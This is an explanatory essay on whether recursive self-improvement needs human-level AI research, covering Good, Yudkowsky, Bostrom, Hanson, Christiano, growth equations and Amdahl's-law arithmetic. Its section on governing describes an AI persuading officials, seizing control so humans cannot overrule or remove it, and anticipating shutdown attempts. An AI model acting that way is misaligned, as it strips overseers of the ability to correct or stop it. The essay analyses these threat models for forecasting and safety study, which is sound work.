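# Does recursive self-improvement require human-level AI research, and could AI gain influence over governments first?

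## The two questions and the terms they depend on

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more to the design of the next ones. The best-known argument that such a process could surpass human intelligence is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under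 control".

Good's argument rests on a very strong premise, that the machine beats people at everything, including engineering, oratory, negotiation and strategy. This doesn't establish whether the process needs all of those abilities to start, or which of them would arrive first. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the design of a better machine has to repeat, a step Good left unstated, with one system building a second, which builds a third. The gains could grow or shrink with each round. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a case where they shrink. A program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own code, might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

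Good also considered politics. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected explosive scientific progress to follow, and thought such machines could then give useful political and economic advice. If America and Russia each built one, the two machines might confer by satellite and decide to merge, "a possible route to world government". In his account, research ability comes first and leads to political influence. Alan Turing had been vaguer about the order. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes him as expecting, in 1951, that thinking machines would quickly outstrip human powers and, "at some stage", take control.

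### Necessary, sufficient, or merely first

Many forecasts now treat human-level AI research as the threshold for most of what Good described. An AI system reaches this level when it can do every task of a leading AI researcher, from choosing questions to interpreting results, at least as well as the human and at a comparable or lower cost. The cost condition matters because a company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

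Calling this ability a threshold conflates three claims: that recursive self-improvement cannot happen without it, that an intelligence explosion follows once it exists, and that AI will not have serious influence over governments before then. Any of the three could be true while the others are false.

Whether recursive self-improvement requires human-level AI research depends a good deal on how the term is defined. Ord uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes both an AI that improves its own files and one that builds a new system. By that definition, human-level research is not required. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) reserves the term for a system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised version in the next round. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the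 AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a further requirement, that the changes increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its score on some task.

Under a broad definition, examples of recursive self-improvement are easy to find but not very informative. The open question is how far the loop can run, and whether it can speed up, under partial automation, when AI does some research tasks but humans must still do the rest. A rising share of AI labour does not settle this question because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, more AI participation is not yet a sustained process in which each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. Opinions also differ on how advanced AI must be before the loop could start. The research group Epoch AI, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), allows that an intelligence explosion could, on some definitions, begin well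 before full automation, because AI would already be giving researchers a substantial boost. Yampolskiy reports critics who held instead that the process needs greater-than-human ability to start.

Whether human-level AI research is sufficient is a separate question. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. In their account, better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI. They also describe factors that work against this loop, including diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time. Much of the dispute concerns the software feedback loop, in which the acceleration comes only from better algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of chips stays fixed. The outcome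 then depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how much progress extra research labour produces after diminishing returns. Fully automated research speeds up over time if these returns are above a threshold, but slows down if they are below it, even with no human bottlenecks.

The claim about governments, by contrast, concerns the order in which abilities arrive. An AI might gain political influence while it is still a mediocre researcher, or a company might automate its research before any official noticed. The answer depends partly on whether research skill carries over to other work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about this. Some thought it self-evident that a system highly capable at AI research would also succeed at many other things, which include persuading people. Others thought such a system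 would fall far short in other fields without costly efforts to gather data and adapt it to each one. If the second group is right, skill at research and skill at persuasion develop separately.

A crucial capability is a single skill, such as social manipulation, that could give an AI dangerous power even if the AI is not superhuman in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation and the improvement of AI as separate AI "superpowers".

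### How developers make an AI model

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and to need teaching much as a child does. A lot of later writing instead described a program that reads and rewrites its own source code, but modern AI is closer to what Good expected. Yampolskiy suggested that RSI might stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement", since after enough rewriting it is hard to say what the "self" refers to.

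A model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mainly of a huge number of numerical values, called weights, arranged in a neural network. The hand-written code that runs it is short and does little except combine the input with the weights. The weights hold the model's knowledge and determine how it behaves, and a training run, rather than a programmer, sets their values. During training, a program feeds the network a passage of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across a vast quantity of text, on many thousands of chips working together. Chan and colleagues say such runs can last three months or more.

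Because a full run is expensive, researchers try their ideas on small models first. They change the layout of the network, the mix of data or the rule for adjusting the weights, train a small version, and compare it with the old one. They then have to judge whether the gain will hold at full size, which it sometimes doesn't. Computing power used on a poor experiment is unavailable for a good one, so people in the field highly value research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the time and computing power.

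After the main training run, developers refine the model by having it attempt problems in, say, mathematics or programming, checking the answers automatically, and adjusting the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Engineers then surround the finished model with ordinary software, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls the harness: the standing instructions, the tools the model can use, its stored notes, and the code that calls it repeatedly until a job is done.

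So "self-programming" can mean several things for such a system. The easiest is rewriting the harness, which is normal code, so a change takes effect at once. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that this route plausibly has a ceiling while the weights stay fixed, although its formal argument assumes the ceiling and does not prove it. An AI can also write practice problems or mark answers for the refinement stage, which changes the weights of the next version. Or it can do what human researchers do and alter the training code, test the change on small models, and start a new run. This produces a successor and leaves the original system unchanged. No human or AI has a method for making a system a better scientist by editing its weights directly.

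Deep self-improvement by a modern model therefore looks a lot like AI research at a company, with the same need for chips, experiments and waiting. It also needs a way to tell whether a change helped. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests, with a human auditing the results. Few study systems that also revise the standard. The most advanced work happens inside companies, though, and the survey can only cover what they publish.

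### Four levels of contribution to research

*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides building a model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing the code and overseeing the training. Research means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Anthropic also describes a small test that makes a convenient running example. The task is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks.

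An AI assistant helps with parts of this. A researcher finds the slow part of the code and asks the AI for a faster version of one function, or for an explanation of an error message. The researcher then pastes in the answer, runs the program and times it. The researcher still makes every decision and does most of the work of putting things together.

A delegated worker is an AI that carries out a whole task. The researcher provides the code, the checks and the goal, and the AI rewrites, runs and times the code repeatedly until it has a result to report. Anthropic's test works this way. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. An AI can thus be far better than people at a delegated task and still be a delegated worker, because a person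 chose the goal and the measure of success. OpenAI's "research intern" is also a delegated worker. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the company's definition as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

At the level of full replacement, the system has to find the task itself. It works out whether slow training is holding back the group's experiments or whether the data need work instead. It decides how much computing power a speed-up merits and writes the correctness checks. It notices when a faster version passes those checks but trains a worse model, and it judges whether the trick will carry over to a full-size run. If it does all this and the rest of the job as well as a leading researcher, at similar cost, it meets the definition of human-level AI research. OpenAI's *Research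 acceleration* (2026) describes the company's aim to build an "automated AI researcher", with a target date of March 2028 according to eWeek. Whether such a system would meet the definition depends on how much of this decision-making it could do.

A superhuman researcher would do the same job better than any human. It might find a way to train the small model without most of the original code, or learn from a few small runs what people discover only from large ones.

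Real systems reach different levels on different tasks. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an open model for mathematics and search, core contributors rated AI's autonomy on each task using a five-level scale. They put it at the fourth level for running experiments and deploying the model, but at the second for designing the network and its learning algorithms. Epoch AI splits the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and scores each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Another common measure is the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It is more informative about delegated work than about choosing the work, because someone has to specify a task before anyone can time it.

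An AI's authority within a company can also differ from its ability. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) separates the execution of research from its review and from decision-making, and treats the handover to AI as complete only when AI agents have both the capability and the authority for all three. A company may keep people in charge of decisions that an AI could make just as well, or competitive pressure may lead it to delegate decisions to an AI that makes them badly. Figures on how a company divides work between people and AI are therefore an imperfect guide to what its AI can do.

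### Three senses of governing

The gap between ability and authority is wider in politics. Influence over government means the ability to shape the decisions of human institutions. An AI could have it by persuading people, by advising or administering with delegated authority, or by controlling those institutions outright.

Persuading voters or officials leaves all formal power with humans. It requires fluent language, a sense of what moves a particular audience, and a channel for reaching it, but not months of reliable work or even being right. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged access to the most advanced systems could threaten existing institutions through targeted persuasion of key decision-makers. In that case, people choose the aim and use the AI's skill to pursue it, so it is unclear whether the influence is the AI's. The same is true when a campaign uses a chatbot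 to win votes with a message its staff chose.

Advising and administering instead require steady accuracy over long periods, knowledge of the law and local circumstances, and enough trust that officials act on the output. How capable the AI must be depends on the people who delegate to it, and they may accept a low standard. Good remarked in 1962 that the machines' political suggestions would have to be sensible, and that they would also need "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He was at least partly joking, but authority does depend on appearances as well as competence.

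Holding control means that humans can no longer overrule the AI or remove it, which is much harder to achieve. The AI would have to keep its computers running against opposition, anticipate attempts to switch it off, and either command force or keep the cooperation of those who do. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough to let its holder dominate the world. An AI might gain one through an intelligence explosion. Delegation may be another route, since Chan and colleagues note that automating key state functions could reduce the number of people whose consent is needed to seize power, though the one who seizes it might be a human ruler with obedient machines. An experiment in which a chatbot changes voters' minds is good evidence about persuasion, but weak evidence about whether an AI could run a ministry, and weaker still about whether it could keep control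 of one against the wishes of its staff.

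## Theory: why AI research is thought to be the threshold, and whether it must be human level

The argument for treating AI research as the threshold starts from Good's observation that designing machines is intellectual work. If minds do all of that work, a good enough artificial mind could do it too, without needing to be good at much else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the modern version in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He describes the researcher's job as reading the literature, thinking of questions, writing code to test them, interpreting the results and starting again. All of this happens on a computer, so an AI could do it without robots or a laboratory. He adds that some of the biggest advances of the past decade were very simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output. These ideas do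 look simple now, but that is limited evidence that they were easy to find, since researchers also tried plenty of simple ideas that failed.

Labour of this kind would also be easy to copy, up to the limit of a company's chips. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of researchers on OpenAI's capacity, which they put at around 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. Aschenbrenner expected about 100 million by 2027, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory. A company could also run fewer copies at higher speed, such as one million at 100 times human pace.

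These figures count tokens, and they can be converted into a number of researchers only if the AI is already as good as the expert. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might never have the idea that one excellent researcher would. This is the main reason the argument refers to human-level ability.

The extra labour creates a feedback loop because research results then add to the research workforce. If AI does the research, finding a way to run a model at half the cost doubles that workforce, whereas the same discovery by human researchers leaves their number unchanged. Chan and colleagues estimate that under full automation, efficiency gains at today's pace would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Aschenbrenner concluded that automated researchers could probably fit a decade of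 algorithmic progress into a year or less.

Human-level ability is a convenient threshold because beyond it, recursive self-improvement can continue without people. But none of these steps in the argument rules out some self-improvement below that level.

### Yudkowsky's feedback loop and Bostrom's crossover

Older versions of the argument put the threshold elsewhere. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson online about whether an AI could improve itself explosively, or "foom" (collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky explained the feedback with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total return grows by the same amount each year, so *y* = *mt*, where *y* is the total return, *t* is time and *m* is a constant. If the owner reinvests the interest, the rate of growth is proportional to the total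 so far, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially.

In Yudkowsky's account, human progress has lacked one such connection. People used their brains to gain knowledge, and used that knowledge to gain more, but nobody used it to redesign the brain. An AI that improved its own way of thinking would supply that connection. Yudkowsky concluded from equations like these that the loop would seldom run at a moderate pace. Each improvement would usually yield either too little to produce the next one, so the process stops, or more than enough, so it runs away. He did not believe anyone could solve such equations to predict a real system.

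Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement that stops. An optimising compiler, the kind of speed-up program that Yampolskiy described, becomes faster once when applied to its own code and then never improves again. EURISKO, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb, improved some of them, and the better rules made a few further changes before progress stopped. So Yudkowsky's threshold is the point where an AI's improvements to itself are large enough to lead to more improvements. He does not define that point by comparison with a human researcher. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much additional thinking a system gains by putting thought and computing power into building better minds. Those returns are measurable in principle, and his reasons for expecting them to be extreme are open to challenge.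 The world economy, for instance, also reinvests its output, and it has grown by a few percent a year for a long time.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the "crossover" as the point after which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by people's work on it (quoted in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter). Bostrom models the rate of improvement as optimisation power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how difficult the system is to improve). After the crossover, most of this effort comes from the system itself, so the effort grows as the system gets better. In Bostrom's illustration, the crossover comes some time after human-level intelligence.

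The strength of the feedback depends on how much of the developer's own work the product does. Suppose, as in the guide's example, that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next round of improvements comes 1.0005 times as fast, too small a gain to notice. If Google's products did nearly everything its employees needed, a 10% improvement in all of them would make the company close to 10% more productive.

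The guide finds Bostrom's case for a fast transition unconvincing. The case needs an extra assumption, that either growth is already explosive before the crossover or the crossover lies close to human level. A project that relies on the whole world's work would have to outproduce the world to reach the crossover. How far away that is depends on who counts as an outsider. The crossover is remote if outsiders include everyone who designs chips, builds power stations or writes the text that models learn from. If only the people who work on algorithms at one company count, the AI has to outdo a few thousand people at most. Aschenbrenner uses the narrower count, which is reasonable as long as progress in algorithms can continue for a while without much more help from everyone else.

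### Objections to a special threshold

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik doubts that anything special happens when machines can understand and modify themselves. People already understand the source code of AI programs and work on improving it. They were also much smarter than the AI of the time, and it is usually easier to improve something far less intelligent than you than something as smart as you are. By that reasoning, AI should have been "exploding" already, and progress should get harder as it catches up with its designers. Tomasik compares AI to a company that is chasing the market leader and can see what to aim for and copy it.

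He also warns that exponential growth can be slower than linear growth for a very long time. Suppose human engineers add 10 points a year to a system that starts at 100, while a self-improving system grows by 2% a year from the same start. The self-improving system takes about 135 years to pull ahead.

The best reply to Tomasik is that he compares the difficulty of the two jobs but not the labour available for each. AI companies have thousands of human researchers, who took decades to raise and educate, and a better algorithm does not produce more of them. Tomasik grants much of this. He says an AI thinking 10,000 times faster than a person would be worth 10,000 engineers, if the work scales that way, and he regards speed and copying as perhaps the strongest arguments for a rapid takeoff. He adds that these advantages might produce a single jump rather than a lasting increase in growth.

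Another reply is that people don't understand modern models in the way he supposed. The weights are mostly opaque and researchers have to improve models by experiment, so being smarter than the model is less of an advantage. However, an AI doing the research would also have no privileged view of its own weights, and could improve a rival company's model as easily as its own. Tomasik was therefore right that it makes little difference whether the machine works on itself. The important factors are how much good research labour there is and what it costs.

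His point about catching up also still applies. Current models learned much of what they know by imitating human writing, and there will be less to imitate once they pass the best humans. Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to provide useful demonstrations for superhuman systems. One way around this in mathematics and programming is to train models on problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, as developers already do.

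Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects to the threshold for a different reason. In his 2022 assessment of Yudkowsky's views, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he predicts that AI improving itself will mostly look like AI doing research and development the way humans do. He therefore considers being smart enough to self-improve "not a crucial threshold", because AI will get better at it gradually. He expects AI to contribute in small ways, by suggesting ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can do that, he expects it to speed up safety research a lot too.

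Even so, Christiano writes that the step from AI having a large impact to an unrecognisable world will probably take years rather than decades, and could take months. He thinks AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing a large majority within a few years. He may since have come to expect even faster change. According to a commenter in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

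According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky answers that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts, but it doesn't restore the case for a threshold, because progress can be gradual even if nobody knew at the time which measure would show it.

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger concede more. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They write that the self-improvement argument was meant to show that sufficiently smart AI would leave humans far behind, and that it never depended on an AI reading its own source code. A commenter disputes this history, noting that the institute once planned to build an AI of that kind, a "seed AI". Soares and Bensinger also accept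 that humans might build an AI that "can do crazy stuff before it does much self-improvement", such as a system so complicated and messy that it masters a dangerous technology before it can understand its own mind. If that is possible, AI could gain other dangerous abilities before it can do AI research.

In his objection, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results private, and emerge able to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, but its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving the tools, and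 Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop lacked its most important part, because the mouse helped people work but did not change the brains that had designed it. An AI's output could go directly into the next AI. This difference is real, but it leaves Hanson's question about the small insights unanswered. An AI company might get around this problem by using millions of AI researchers, who would form a large community and start with much of what humanity has written. These researchers could not so easily replace the engineers, factories and customers that supply chips and feedback from real use.

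The present AI industry gives Hanson's view mixed support. Aschenbrenner mentions an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the leading laboratories produce most of the important progress. If improvement came from a wide community, the academics should contribute more. But Bradbury's explanation is that academics lack computing power, which is awkward for Aschenbrenner because it implies that adding researchers without adding chips achieves little. Aschenbrenner answers that many academics worked on the wrong problems and lacked the laboratories' private knowledge. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from this comparison which is right.

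### The arithmetic of partial automation

If AI gets better at research by degrees, how much does a partly automated laboratory gain? A formula from computer engineering called Amdahl's law gives a first answer. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster than before. The human part still takes 1 − *s*, and the automated part now takes *s*/*k*. The whole project therefore speeds up by

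1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

The table shows how many times faster the whole project becomes.

| Share of work automated | Automated part 10 times faster | Automated part 100 times faster | Automated part infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Automating half of AI research can at most double its pace, however good the AI is. Automating 90% raises the limit to 10 times the original pace, and automating 99% raises it to 100 times. If AI capabilities rise steadily, as Christiano expects, research could therefore still speed up in a way that looks sudden.

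The share *s* is a share of the time the work takes, not of the output. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, and writing code used to take 30% of a researcher's time, then *s* is only 24%. Even if the AI wrote that code instantly, research would go only about 1.3 times as fast.

The formula also shows that if the human share of the work stays fixed, each improvement to the AI does less to speed up the next. With 90% of the work automated and AI working 10 times faster than people, research runs 5.3 times as fast. If the extra research doubles the AI's speed, the overall figure rises to 6.9, and two more doublings raise it to 8.2 and then 9.0. It can approach 10 but never reach it. To keep doubling the overall pace, the laboratory has to keep halving the part that AI cannot speed up, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Chan and colleagues cite modelling work which found that fast enough automation of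 both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks.

Aschenbrenner accepts this reasoning. He writes that if AI automates 70% of something, the other 30% soon becomes the bottleneck, and that the last 10% of an AI researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate. He guesses that systems able to do over 90% of the work would speed up progress by three times or more. This guess is fairly cautious, because under Amdahl's law a threefold gain at 90% requires the automated part to run only about four times faster than humans. He expects the remaining work to delay full automation by a couple of years at most.

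Real research is more flexible than the formula, which treats a project as a fixed list of tasks. A laboratory can use more AI work to reduce the human work it still needs. If human judgment about which experiment to run makes up 10% of the work, AI might test small versions of every candidate and leave a person to choose among the best few. If this cut the human part to 5%, the maximum speedup would double from 10 times to 20 times. Some tasks might also disappear, since a team of AI systems may not need the meetings and slide presentations that people use to keep each other informed.

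The work left to people can also grow. AI that produces ten times as many results gives people ten times as many to check, unless they automate the checking or skip it. If extra review raises the human share from 10% to 15%, the maximum speedup falls from 10 times to under 7. Skipping the review restores the speed, but the laboratory may then build on errors. The formula does not capture this risk, because it assumes that the work is equally good either way.

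Even full automation may not remove the limit altogether, because some of the time AI research takes is spent waiting for chips to finish experiments and training runs, and automating the researcher doesn't shorten that wait. If waiting takes up a fifth of a project, even a perfect automated researcher could make the project at most five times faster, unless it needed fewer or smaller experiments. Aschenbrenner thinks it would. He reports that colleagues at AI laboratories agreed that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could reduce the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Even so, he expected roughly a million times more research labour to make progress only about 10 times faster.

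### Improvement by search and automatic scoring

AI can also improve AI without anything like a researcher's judgment. A program generates many small changes to a piece of code, a test scores each one, and the program keeps the best and generates variations on them. Only a few of the changes need to help, provided the test is reliable and can be run many times. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the harness around a coding model, both use this method. The method is well suited to Anthropic's task of making training code run faster, because a computer can time each version and check the results without a person.

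Human-level judgment is not logically necessary even for very large improvements in intelligence. Natural selection is the extreme case. Yudkowsky points out that it produced the human brain without intelligent insight, and he sees no sign that the search met diminishing returns. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and a company needs to know what the search will cost.

The time and computing power needed to find an improvement depend mostly on the test. Suppose one proposed change in a thousand is useful. If each test takes a minute, a single machine will find a useful change in about 17 hours on average. If each test requires a three-month training run, the same search takes 250 years on one set of chips, or three months on a thousand sets. Research taste matters most when tests are this demanding, because a researcher who can narrow a thousand candidates down to ten avoids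 nearly all of the training runs.

Small improvements take a lot of testing to confirm, even when each test is quick. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, describes a chess program that its programmer expects to be 1% better than the last version. In his example, confirming this takes more than 10,000 games between the two versions, or about a day on a home computer. The true number is probably higher, because two equal programs would often score 5,050 to 4,950 by luck. If no games were drawn, it would take about 40,000 games to be reasonably sure. Halving the size of the improvement quadruples the number of games needed. A system that has already made its easy gains therefore needs more and more testing to find out whether it is still improving.

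Chan and colleagues argue that AI research suits this approach better than biology does, because feedback in biology is often slower, noisier and more expensive. AI systems can change a training method, run it and see what happens. They can test much of the work this way, including how fast code runs, how much memory it uses, and how well a small model predicts text. This works less well for the decisions that matter most to a company, such as whether a new design will still be better at full size or whether a line of research will produce useful results in two years.

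A search can also run out of ways to raise its score. Yudkowsky's compiler stopped improving because the same program can only be made so much faster. A system that speeds up training code will eventually have little left to gain, and further progress will depend on choosing something else to measure. People currently make most of those choices.

### What has to reach human level

Turchin argues that self-improvement could begin in a system that lacks general human-level ability but is unusually good at writing code or at some other narrow kind of optimisation. Theory supports this, but self-improvement is much harder to sustain than to start, and Turchin's own example, EURISKO, stalled.

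Sustained acceleration requires the human share of the work to keep shrinking, so it may well depend on the last few tasks that AI takes over. AI doesn't have to match a leading researcher at each of them. It might be worse at choosing experiments but make up for it by running many more, or the laboratory might reorganise the work so that that task hardly matters. Human-level AI research is therefore a stricter condition than sustained acceleration requires.

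A large temporary acceleration requires even less. If people always had to do 5% of the work, research could in principle run almost 20 times as fast as before, and a year of progress would take under three weeks. That would count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, even if humans were still needed and the pace eventually levelled off. It would require AI to be extremely fast at the other 95%, and enough chips for the experiments. This speed is plausible because AI abilities are uneven. Aschenbrenner expects that by the time AI reaches human level at the part of the job it does worst, it will be well beyond human level at things that are easier to train, such as coding. In that case, much of the acceleration would come before there was a human-level AI researcher. How much depends on which tasks are hardest to automate and how much they slow down the rest,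 and Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on either.

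## Growth models: when automated research would accelerate AI progress

If AI did all the research, each improvement would add to the research workforce, but the next improvement would be harder to find. Growth models compare the strength of these two effects. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the researcher needs half as much computing power to run, so the same chips can run two copies.

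Suppose the next halving of the cost takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each halving takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first takes two months, the second a month and a half, and the third about five weeks. The infinite series of halvings would finish in eight months. The pace stays constant at the threshold between these two cases, where each halving takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

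### The standard equation

Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the level of technology, here meaning how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the pace by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β, so if β is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

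When AI does all the research, the number of researchers depends on the technology itself. If *C* is the computing power available to run them, then *L* = *C* × *A*, as in the toy example. Putting this into the first equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × (*CA*)^λ × *A*^(1 − β) = *k* × *A*^(1 + λ − β),

where *k* = δ × *C*^λ stays constant as long as the stock of chips does. A doubling of *A* now has two effects on the percentage growth rate. The extra labour multiplies it by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β.

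For example, if λ is 0.9 and β is 0.4, the exponent on *A* is 1.5. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the next doubling takes 71% as long. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. According to the equation, *A* reaches 68 times its starting level after 36 months and about 1,800 times after 40, then becomes infinite just before 41 months, a point mathematicians call a singularity. If the two values are swapped, so that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.9, the doublings take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months, and the growth rate keeps falling.

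Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The question is whether the equation fits for long enough to matter. Human population growth is one precedent. According to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), the population took about 1,100 years to double from its level in the year 0, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they had more ideas about how to farm it. Growth has since slowed because birth rates fell, which an equation fitted to the earlier centuries would not have predicted.

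### Returns to research effort

Papers usually express the condition for acceleration in terms of a single number, *r*, the returns to research effort, but they define it differently. Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is 1.5 in the example above. Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, which is 2.25 in that example. Forethought defines *r* as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. This also equals λ/β under the standard equation, because technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort when effort grows at a steady percentage rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates this ratio by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

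The threshold is 1 under all of these definitions, since both the exponent and the ratio exceed 1 when λ is greater than β. Away from the threshold, the numbers are not interchangeable. The ratio also doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates, which depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.45 and β were 0.2, the ratio would still be 2.25, but each doubling would take 84% as long as the last instead of 71%. From here on, *r* means the ratio.

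### The time it takes to go round the loop

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous. In the example with an exponent of 1.5, the twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours and the thirtieth about 23 minutes. Real improvements come in steps, some of which involve training runs that last months.

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once. If it can't fall below some minimum, even a few minutes, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity, however large the improvements are. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the chips they ran on. If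 the first doubling took two years, the next one year, then six months and so on, the doubling times would add up to four years. But generation times of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would never produce a singularity, because they shrink too slowly and their sum grows without limit.

Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity. Ord's example is

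d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*.

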